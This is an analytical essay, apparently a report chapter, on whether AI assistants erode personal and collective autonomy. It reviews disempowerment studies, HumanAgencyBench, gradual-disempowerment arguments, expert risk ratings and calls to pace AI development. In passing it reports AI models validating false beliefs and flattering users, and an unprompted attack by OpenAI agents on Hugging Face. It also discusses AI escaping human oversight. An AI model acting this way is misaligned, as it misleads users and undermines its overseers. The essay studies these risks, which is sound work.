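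These ratings suggest that user approval is a poor measure of autonomy, but they do not show that people prefer to lose autonomy, because users rated whole conversations and never saw the alternative answer. A person in distress may also give a thumbs up because Claude was kind, regardless of what it said about her husband.

High approval need not push training towards disempowerment. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each and chose among them using a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the answers overall. A company that relied on this preference model would neither greatly worsen the problem nor fix it.

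Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A change in who gives feedback, or why, could produce this rise even if disempowerment potential had not become more common across all conversations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If better models halve the complaints and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.25%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rise occurred within high-risk subjects too, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain all of it. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause.

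### One conversation at a time

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so their study would miss a pattern that shows only across several. Suppose the accountant asks Claude in March whether to leave her firm, in April which town to live in and in May whether to end a friendship. Each conversation might be rated mild or moderate, but together they show her handing over most of her important decisions, which is the pattern that matters most for autonomy over a whole life.

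A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people are affected, because the 1,140 flagged conversations could have come from 1,140 people or from 200. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random across conversations, a person with 500 conversations a year would have about a 32% chance of encountering it at least once. Most users would never encounter it if it kept recurring in the same few people's conversations.

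Shares of users are easy to confuse with shares of conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI data indicating that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of acute mental health crises such as psychosis or mania. The 0.076% in Sharma and colleagues' study is a share of conversations.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how safe Claude appears. Claude models also did the rating, and a model that tends to endorse users' beliefs might miss cases where another version of itself endorsed them too readily. However, Anthropic published findings that reflect badly on its product, and the researchers released their prompts and rating scales so that others could study other assistants.

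Outsiders still cannot repeat the study on the same conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies limited access to such data as a major obstacle to independent research on autonomy. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, but a company could let outside researchers run their own classifier on its servers and take away only the totals. They could then check the results without exposing any user.

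### Testing the model instead of the user

Researchers can avoid using private data by testing how AI models respond to invented users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six kinds of behaviour they expected to support human agency. They define agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
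|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd priority, such as a love of palindromes, over money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Handing a major life decision back to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
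| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as, say, a partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 3,000 possible user messages, and an automated process narrowed them down to 500 varied ones. Another model then graded the responses. Each response started with ten points and lost points for any specified faults. In one test, a statistics student asked for help understanding a result without being given a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment and asked guiding questions, and kept all ten points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer directly and scored zero.

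A model that did well on one behaviour often did badly on another. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but had the lowest scores for avoiding value manipulation. On handing decisions back, scores averaged 59.5% for Anthropic's models and 17.8% for xAI's. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

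*HumanAgencyBench* measures how models behave, not what happens to the people who use them. If a model refuses to choose a job for someone, she might think harder about the choice, or she might go to another chatbot that will choose for her. Clarifying questions might help her work out what she wants, but they also help an assistant take over more of the task. The benchmark also tests only single replies. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials to find out how these behaviours affect people.

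It also relies on disputed judgements about agency. An accountant who has thought about a job offer for a month and wants a second opinion might reasonably resent an assistant that keeps asking what they think instead of giving one. When 468 people rated a sample of the responses, they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, an individual's ratings agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32, while the grading model's ratings agreed with the average human rating at 0.58. This is reassuring about the grader, but the disagreement among people suggests they have no shared standard for it to match.

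Developers could also train a model to pass such tests without making it better for users, so Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target. Benchmarks in general can miss problems that appear in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs, yet scored similarly to more reliable models on benchmarks. For reasons like this, the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence argues that evaluators should test a system together with its tools, setting and users.

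### A formula for empowerment

Another approach is to calculate how much difference a person's actions can make. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research, "empowerment" has a mathematical meaning unrelated to Sharma and colleagues' use of "disempowerment". It is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and the later states of the world. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With *A* for the action and *S* for the later state, it is

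I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)],

where the sum runs over every combination of action and state. Here p(a) is how often the person takes action *a*, p(s|a) is the probability that this action leads to state *s*, and p(s) is how often state *s* occurs overall. Empowerment is the highest value that this can reach under any way of choosing actions.

In a deterministic world, each action leads to one definite state. The value is then highest when the person's choices make all *n* reachable states equally likely. Each state has a probability of 1/*n*, so every logarithm in the sum is log₂ *n*, and so is the total. If the accountant can bring about four different states, her empowerment is 2 bits. With two states it is 1 bit, and if the same thing will happen whatever she does, it is 0.

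Uncertainty about the results of her actions lowers her empowerment. Suppose she has two actions, and each has its intended result 90% of the time and the opposite result otherwise. Her empowerment is then about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if both actions always worked.

The formula measures something that matters for agency, since people need to be able to affect what happens to them. But options that a person does not understand can raise her score. Suppose the accountant's pension scheme offers two funds, and she knows what each would mean for her retirement. The provider then adds two more with descriptions she cannot follow. She can now bring about four states instead of two, so her empowerment doubles from 1 bit to 2. She is no more autonomous than before if she ignores the new funds, and she may be less so if she lets her assistant pick one because the choice has become too confusing.

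Someone choosing at random would even reach the maximum. If the accountant picked among the four funds by rolling a four-sided die, her actions would carry the full 2 bits of information about the outcome, but the outcome would not depend on what she wanted.

One possible fix is to measure the information between her *aims* and the results. Suppose she is equally likely to want any of the four retirements. If she understands the funds and chooses accordingly, the measure gives 2 bits, and if she picks blindly, it gives 0. This accounts for competence, but it would still give the highest score to a person whose aims came from manipulation.

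The formula also treats all states alike. A choice among four colours of office paint counts for 2 bits, while the choice between staying at the firm and leaving counts for 1. Sturgeon and colleagues mention a related quantity, "power", which measures how well someone could pursue a range of possible goals. It gives more weight to states that are useful for many purposes, so money in the bank would count for more than a choice of paint. But a person can score highly on this measure without knowing which goals are her own.

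### What a decisive study would need

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research that follows people over time, partly because long or socially complex relationships with chatbots are new. Researchers therefore struggle to tell a short period of adjustment from a lasting loss. A decisive study would have to last for years and begin before participants came to depend on an assistant.

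A study of AI's long-term effects on autonomy would need random assignment, but researchers cannot keep a group of adults away from AI for years. They could instead assign different kinds of assistant. One group might get an ordinary assistant, another might get one that asks for the user's own view before giving advice, and a third might receive support and payment for using AI less. The researchers should compare everyone by assigned group, even those who ignored the assignment, as in the protocol Trattner proposes for fact-checking. Otherwise one group could look better because only its most determined members followed the assignment and were counted.

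Researchers would have to measure each part of autonomy separately. At the start, participants could describe in writing what they value and how they hope to live in five years. Every six months, they could rate how autonomous they feel, take tests on new material without AI, and encounter a few errors planted in the assistant's output during ordinary use. Some organisations might provide data on errors more cheaply by running "reliance drills", a proposed practice in which employers periodically test whether staff depend too much on AI. Participants could also spend a month without the assistant, to show whether they can still manage if they want to stop using it.

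Changes in values would be the hardest to assess. With participants' consent, researchers could randomly give some an assistant that slightly favoured career over leisure and give others one that slightly favoured leisure. Interviewers who did not know which assistant each participant had used could then show participants their earlier statements and ask what had changed and why. One person's answer might be a rationalisation, but if the two groups' values moved in opposite directions, the assistants would have caused the difference. Asking participants whether they endorsed the change after learning this would help to show whether it was a loss.

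The number of people a study would need depends on which harm researchers want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, by the usual statistical standard, they need about 1,600 people in each. If severe dependence affected one person in 1,000 in one group and two in 1,000 in the other, detecting that difference would take about 23,500 people in each group, and researchers would have to recruit more than 29,000 for each if a fifth dropped out. A trial large enough to detect a general decline could therefore easily miss a doubling of a rare, severe outcome, so researchers would also need to follow a much larger number of ordinary users, with their consent, across all their conversations.

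Dropouts could bias the results as well as shrink the sample. People who have become dependent on an assistant may be the least willing to give it up for a month. If they leave, the remaining participants will look more independent than the original group was. Trattner recommends reporting dropouts by group and checking how far plausible assumptions about the missing people would change the conclusion.

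The study should also be able to show that AI does no serious harm. A small or imprecise study can miss a large effect, so failing to find a significant effect is not enough. Researchers would have to decide in advance the smallest loss that would matter, and then show that the whole range of plausible effects falls below it.

By the time such a study ended, developers would have replaced the assistants it tested, so researchers would need to record which versions people had used and judge how far the results still applied. Randomly assigning individuals would also reveal little about effects that appear only when almost everyone relies on AI, because people in every group would have the same employers, media and government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the possibility that individual losses accumulate into wider social effects as highly speculative, and says researchers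 have no empirical methods for detecting or measuring such effects.

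## From individual dependence to loss of collective control

Researchers cannot yet measure whether individual losses of autonomy add up to wider social effects, so the case for worrying about such effects is still speculative and rests mainly on arguments about how they could arise. These arguments concern collective autonomy, a society's capacity to direct its own institutions, such as its government, economy and media.

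A society can lose this capacity while each of its members still decides freely. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines the head of a hammer company who has known his workers' families for years and doesn't want to lay the workers off. But a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, and most customers want the cheapest hammer, so he has to automate or close. Nobody has deceived him or his customers, and they all act for their own reasons. If the same thing happens in every industry, people may end up in a society that none of them would have chosen. They could still act together to prevent this, for instance by passing a law, but if they lose that ability, they have lost collective autonomy.

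### One adviser for a whole town

Sensible deference can also weaken a group's judgement. Suppose 101 residents vote on whether to close a school, and one option is better for the town by everyone's standards. Each resident, judging alone, has a 60% chance of identifying it, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote then picks the better option about 98% of the time, because the mistakes tend to cancel out.

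Now suppose they all follow the same AI assistant, which is right 90% of the time. Every resident votes better than before, so by Raz's test each may be justified in deferring to it on a matter like this. But the town now chooses correctly only 90% of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the assistant is wrong. Anyone who controls the assistant can also decide the vote.

The example exaggerates the loss. Real voters read the same newspapers and talk to the same neighbours, so they already tend to make similar mistakes without AI. Residents might also use several assistants, though this would help less if developers had trained them in similar ways. Many votes also depend on what people value, so no option is simply correct. Still, a study that found every resident judging better with AI would not detect that the town as a whole was deciding worse.

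A society can also keep its collective autonomy when individuals lose some of theirs. It doesn't need everyone to be able to read contracts, as long as it has enough good lawyers and people can tell whom to trust. The number of people who depend on AI is therefore a poor measure of whether their society still controls its institutions.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known argument that humanity could lose control. Its hypothesis is that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in those areas. This concerns humanity as a whole, unlike the situational disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues looked for in single conversations.

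People control institutions explicitly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also keep serving human interests because they cannot function without human participation. For example, a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey. People rarely think of this dependence as a safeguard because every society has had it.

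AI could remove the leverage people have because firms and states need them. A firm that can replace its workers no longer has to fear a strike, and a government with an army of machines no longer has to fear that soldiers will refuse an order out of sympathy for a crowd. Kulveit told CBS News that states now need citizens to pay taxes and fight. He compared future states run largely on AI to today's oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for revenue.

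People could also lose control over culture, even if they still read, watch and talk. Until now, an idea could spread only if people found it worth repeating, which gave them some power over which ideas survived. If AI systems produce most of what people read, and adjust it to whatever holds their attention, ideas could spread widely without doing their readers any good.

These losses could reinforce one another, so people cannot count on using one institution to repair another. Firms that no longer need workers can spend the money they save on lobbying. A government that collects most of its revenue from those firms has less reason to side with the workers they dismissed. AI-written media can then persuade the public that the arrangement is fair, which makes a political response less likely.

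*Gradual disempowerment*, a page from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that humans could lose control even if developers succeed in preventing AI systems from seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be effectively irreversible, and they class it as an existential catastrophe, a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

The first step of the argument is open to doubt, because institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again and care for people who have never been able to work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have votes and working relatives, and live in a state that still depends on labour. That is true, but it doesn't show how much of their protection comes from the state's need for labour and how much from votes, law and ordinary concern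 for others. If the need for labour contributes little, people would lose little protection when the state no longer needed it.

The comparison with oil states has a similar weakness. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed them for anything.

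### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the later steps. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes a scenario in which harms from AI, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. He mainly objects that both accounts are technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as the driving force and leave people little to do except adapt.

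He explains what they leave out with an image from Alex Roland's book *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. A country with robots that can make hammers can still decide whether to let factories run without workers. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that competition forces factory owners to automate. This reply is weak for competing firms, since a government can impose the same rules on all of them, but stronger for competing governments, because nobody can do the same to them. For example, a state that keeps slower human commanders may lose a war to one that replaces them with AI.

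Jedlička also objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes the risks worse. A firm that replaces its staff with AI may spend the savings on lobbying, but the dismissed workers have votes, time and a grievance. They may organise, and politicians may compete for their support. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, given how often new technology has provoked conflict.

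This is a serious gap in the argument, but whether opposition would succeed depends on when it comes. A strike by accountants, for example, has power only while firms still need accountants. People have the most leverage early on, when the losses are small and easy to miss. By the time most people are alarmed, votes may be their only remaining leverage, and votes count for less if officials and police no longer depend on public cooperation.

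Opposition could also make things worse, and Jedlička does not predict a good outcome. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI, just as rumours that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. He also lists lock-in, where early choices become hard to undo, among the processes that could shape the outcome. His argument therefore counts more against the claim that gradual disempowerment is the natural course of events than against the claim that it is possible.

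### Shares and votes

Another reply is that people do not need jobs to stay in control. If AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its owners and users want, people could live on dividends from companies that use AI, or on taxes those companies pay, and keep choosing their governments. Shareholders already control firms where they have never worked. An aligned assistant might even make voters more powerful by reading every bill and explaining how it would affect them.

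This reply works against one version of the worry. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on the disempowerment scenario to map a path from widespread use of AI, through job losses, to people being unable to afford to survive. Dividends or redistribution would prevent that outcome, but people who have enough to live on can still have no say in how their society works.

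Kulveit and colleagues themselves consider ownership, redistribution and voting. The difficulty with all three is that institutions depend on each other. Shares have value only while courts enforce property rights, redistribution lasts only while those in power are willing to continue it, and votes matter only if officials carry out the result. At present, a president who ignores an election needs thousands of people to go along with him. If AI systems do those people's work, he needs only the systems, and alignment does not prevent this if the systems are aligned with him.

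People can also lose the influence that comes with ownership while keeping everything they own. Suppose the accountant has £200,000 invested and spends all the returns, so her wealth stays the same. If total wealth in an AI-run economy doubles every two years, her share of it halves every two years, and after 20 years it is about a thousandth of what it was. Firms then have far less reason to make what she wants, and her votes as a shareholder hardly count.

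Political equality could offset this, because her vote counts just as much when others get richer. The disagreement is therefore about whether laws and elections can restrain powerful people who no longer need anyone's cooperation. We cannot settle this from history, because rulers have always needed some people. The reply does show that losing jobs need not mean losing control, and that people would be safer if they secured their shares and votes while their labour still mattered.

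### When better advice erodes shared knowledge

Even a society with sound elections needs knowledge to govern itself. The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model in which AI advice can erode this knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal of their work, describes how this happens.

In the model, people who look into a problem produce private information, which helps with their own decision, and public information, which adds to what everybody knows. When the accountant works out an odd pension clause, she learns what to do about her own pension, and if she posts the answer on a forum, others can use it too. AI can replace the private information by telling her what to do, but it adds nothing to what everybody knows. She has no reason to consider the public benefit when deciding whether to work out the clause herself, because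 it goes to other people.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how this can end badly. Suppose a perfect decision is worth 100 points when shared knowledge is complete, and proportionately less when it is incomplete. An assistant supplies a fixed share of the available value. A person who also investigates the problem herself gains half of the rest, but spends time and effort worth 10 points. A tenth of shared knowledge goes out of date each year, and it stays complete only if everyone investigates.

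| Share the assistant supplies | Do people investigate? | Points per decision in the first year | Points in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | Yes | 65 | 65 |
| 75% | Yes | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 90% | No | 90 | 0 |

Better advice helps until the last row. With the 90% assistant, investigating would add only 5 points but take 10 points' worth of effort, so everyone sensibly stops. Their decisions are worth 90 points in the first year, 81 in the second and about 73 in the third, by which time they would have been better off with the 75% assistant. Going back to it after ten years would not help, because by then people would share so little knowledge that investigating would still not be worth the effort.

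Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar reach a similar result. In their model, if people readily cut their effort when AI improves, society can settle into a state with little shared knowledge, and more accurate AI can leave people worse off overall, even though each person's choices are reasonable. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* distinguishes what the model demonstrates from the claims in popular summaries. The model shows that shared knowledge could collapse under certain assumptions, but not that it will.

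According to the appraisal, the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge is questionable, and the results depend heavily on it. In the simplified calculation, if AI systems replaced all the knowledge people stopped contributing, decisions would stay at 90 points permanently. If they replaced about 86% of it, people would end up no worse off than with the 75% assistant. AI systems already contribute to mathematics and science, so the strict assumption looks too pessimistic. It is more plausible for knowledge that people gain only by living or working somewhere, such as how a new rule affects small firms in one town.

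The other crucial quantity is how readily people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. If 40% of people kept investigating for themselves however capable the assistant became, because they enjoyed it or their jobs required it, shared knowledge would settle at 40% of its old level instead of disappearing. The Chinese pupils spent less time on homework after they started using AI, which suggests that effort can fall considerably, but homework adds nothing to public knowledge.

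More direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. The appraisal cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there, but treats it as only partial support. Little knowledge has been lost if the missing posts mostly repeated questions that had already been answered, but if programmers now solve new problems in private conversations with AI, others with the same problems may not find the solutions.

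The appraisal also objects that the model's fixed categories of knowledge leave no room for people to turn to new kinds of question once AI has dealt with the old ones. It adds that similar alarms have a long history, though this is weak evidence about a technology that can give advice on almost anything. Finally, it considers the model's remedy politically infeasible. In the simplified calculation, holding assistants at 75% would prevent the collapse, but voters would have to give up better advice today to protect something they cannot see. The appraisal instead recommends better ways to pool knowledge that people have checked.

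### Who checks the AI?

Weaker human judgement could also make AI harder to control. Researchers call it "enfeeblement" when people delegate so much to AI that they can no longer manage without it. An enfeebled society would have trouble noticing or correcting its AI systems' mistakes.

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions on welfare claims each week and gets 20 wrong. An experienced official catches 80% of the errors, so four get through. The system improves until it makes five errors a week, but by then the official has had so little practice that she catches only 20% of them. Four errors still get through, so the office does not notice that her skill has declined. Then an update raises the number of errors to 20 again, and 16 get through.

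Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News about a similar loop. She said that taking people out of a process weakens oversight and erodes the skills of those who are supposed to provide it. If something then goes wrong, only the AI systems themselves may be able to fix it.

The problem could also affect training, which relies partly on people's judgements of a model's answers. If raters become worse at spotting errors, training will reward errors that look convincing, and the next model will be harder to check. Across society, voters who cannot assess how a government uses AI cannot hold the government to account for that use, even if their votes still count.

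None of this requires everyone to be a good overseer. Airlines keep pilots in practice with simulators, and a government could train a few thousand inspectors in the same way. AI systems could help them by checking each other's work, although systems with similar training may miss the same errors. It is harder to keep producing inspectors, because people usually learn to judge difficult cases by doing years of easier ones, which organisations hand over to AI first. A profession can seem healthy for 20 years because its senior members learned their work before AI, but when they retire there may be nobody able to replace them.

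Few technical researchers are studying how likely this is. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from 2025 and found only 10 on any threat to cognition or mental health, and none on deskilling. They suggest that these harms are harder to identify early than harms such as violent content, and that companies have little commercial reason to look for them.

### How 272 experts rated the risk

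Without measurements, researchers can at least ask experts for their judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

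The researchers took their 24 risks, including loss of human agency and autonomy, from *The AI Risk Repository*. Its definition of this risk includes the possibility that people become "cognitively enfeebled" or can no longer shape a fulfilling life. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

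If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts did not expect loss of agency to be among the five most severe risks, which averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. But even with precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Only five risks stayed above 10%, and loss of agency was not one of them, so their estimate for it was between 5% and 10%. One expert explained a similar rating, 10% without precautions and 5% with them, by citing gradual disempowerment as a failure that cheap measures seldom address.

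The experts were more worried about power centralisation, in which a few people or companies gain control through AI. They rated its severity 3.47 and put the chance of catastrophe at 18% without precautions and 11% with them. This risk overlaps with gradual disempowerment, since most people would lose influence in both cases, but under power centralisation some humans would still be in charge.

These percentages are easy to misread because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The experts were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also note that specialists often give extreme long-range outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters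 do.

Other features of the study could have made the ratings for loss of agency too low. Five years is a short time for a gradual process. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, money, civil rights and democratic norms, but autonomy was not one of them. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a slow social change. Over-reliance, a closely related risk, ranked 20th of the 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Experts could classify a society's loss of control over its institutions as a "global democratic collapse", but they might not apply that label to a country where elections still took place and the winners could no longer change anything.

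## The argument for slowing development, and what autonomy is worth

Cars made people less fit, but slower research on engines would have been an odd response. Anyone who thinks that AI's effects on people's judgement are a reason to develop it more slowly has to accept roughly five premises:

1. AI is likely to reduce people's autonomy substantially.
2. The loss is grave enough to weigh against the benefits of developing AI quickly.
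3. Faster development makes the loss larger or harder to reverse.
4. Slowing development would prevent more of the loss than other remedies would.
5. Slowing development does not wrong people who want more advanced AI sooner.

If all five are true, autonomy is a reason to slow frontier development, though not necessarily a decisive one. A government could accept all five and still refuse to slow down because it feared a rival would pull ahead.

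The argument has five premises, and if each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. The argument could still work with less demanding versions of some premises, though. For example, slowing development might be worthwhile even if other remedies did more, as long as it prevented losses the others would not. So far, the evidence for a substantial loss is strongest for schoolwork and short tasks, and weakest for people's values and for society as a whole.

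This argument is a reconstruction, because no prominent advocate of slower development seems to have made all of it. One philosophical paper defends much of the first half.

### A benevolent guardian

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do a wide range of human tasks independently. Krook thinks people would lose their autonomy even if AGI acted in humanity's best interests, and he calls that loss an existential risk.

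He makes four assumptions. The first is that people can think and decide freely, and that no reward can compensate them for losing this ability. The second is that AI's capabilities are growing exponentially, and that it will eventually be smarter than humans at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will hand over more and more decisions, until it becomes illogical to make their own because the results would be worse. The fourth is that institutions will then favour the machines' decisions and resist human ones.

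Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone it considers incapable of looking after themselves. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule, even though she was well enough to go on world tours. Krook fears that AGI would put everyone in this position. He adds that the usual reasoning for a conservatorship would support it, because people really would make worse decisions than the AGI.

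His evidence that AI is improving exponentially is uneven. He cites scores on a US medical licensing exam, which rose from 50% to 62.5% to 90% over three versions of GPT. Three scores are too few to establish an exponential trend, and a score capped at 100% cannot keep growing exponentially. His better evidence is research finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months.

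More fundamentally, the assumptions are hard to combine. If no reward can compensate for losing autonomy, it is never illogical for people to keep making their own decisions, however much better the AGI's would be.

Krook could answer that people lose autonomy gradually, through steps that each look sensible, and end up with a life they would have refused if offered it all at once. This version of the argument is the most useful to advocates of slower development, because people who take the steps more slowly have more chances to notice where they lead.

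Krook concludes that people should be cautious about letting AGI make fundamental life decisions, and suggests research into how humans and AI could work together. He does not call for slower development. His advice is about adoption, and people could follow it however quickly developers improved their models.

### Autonomy in the public calls to slow down

Among public calls to restrain AI development, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* comes closest to citing autonomy. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published it in October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The preamble lists human disempowerment and "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" among people's concerns, alongside economic obsolescence, national security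 and extinction.

The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Requiring public buy-in would protect collective autonomy by giving people a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence. It would do little to protect their own judgement after they had agreed, and people who already relied on AI for advice might ask it whether to agree.

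In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI's capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported the letter as a call to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later.

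The letter does not mention people's capacity to run their own lives. A few signatories came closer to the subject in personal comments. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wrote that pacing would give people time to understand society-wide changes. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes, rather than individual companies, to determine the pace. The letter's harsher critics did not focus on autonomy either. Thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who accused the signatories of understating the danger that AI could wipe out humanity.

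Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. The risks he names are loss of control over AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Two developments had convinced him. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He comes closest to discussing autonomy when he writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used".

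Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense because nobody could have done much with the extra time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he now thinks the time could be used to run companies better, align models more closely with human values, study what happens inside them, and test them more. Alignment work might reduce flattery and manipulation, and so protect authenticity. But nothing on the list would keep the accountant in practice at reading contracts. Anyone who wants a slowdown for the sake of autonomy needs to explain separately how the time would be used.

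In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes laws that include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws similarly urged AI companies to agree on a pace of development, citing the risk of catastrophe.

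The reasons for actual pauses have been similar. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced his company to pause training. He later said that developers might have to pace progress to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. No company appears to have paused training to protect people's ability to judge for themselves.

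A slowdown for safety could still help autonomy while it lasted, but it might end too early. In Krook's scenario, the AGI is safe and does what is best for people. Developers could therefore solve every problem that worries Amodei, return to full speed, and then cause the loss of autonomy that worries Krook. Whether preventing that loss would justify further delay depends on what autonomy is worth.

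### A life run by a perfect adviser

Autonomy is valuable partly as a means to other things. People who decide for themselves can use what they know about their own circumstances, learn from their mistakes, and notice when an adviser has stopped serving them. Autonomy may also be valuable in itself, in which case a life is better just because the person living it directs it.

If autonomy were only a means to good results, losing it would matter least with the advanced systems that a slowdown would delay, because people gain less by overruling a better adviser. The exception is AI that becomes more persuasive without becoming more trustworthy, since people would then be less likely to use their own judgement when they most needed it.

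Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known argument that more matters in a life than how it feels. The machine can give someone any experience she wants, such as writing a great novel, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Once inside, she believes the experience is real. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in for life, because they want to write the novel as well as feel as though they are writing it, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with reality.

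If they are right to refuse, good experiences are not all that matters. But it doesn't follow that autonomy matters, because the machine also takes away real friends, real achievements and the truth. Some people may also refuse because they are attached to the life they have. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine since birth might not want to leave.

The case of a perfect adviser, which is the hardest for Raz's account of authority, is more revealing because it leaves these other things in place. Suppose the accountant always follows such an adviser. Her friends are real, she does the job herself, and she is as happy as she could be in any life open to her. A second accountant makes her own decisions and, through good judgement and some luck, ends up with an otherwise identical life. If autonomy is valuable only as a means, neither life is better than the other.

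Many people would still think the second accountant's life was better, because more of it is her own doing. Nozick described a similar case, a "result machine" that produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced. He found such machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them.

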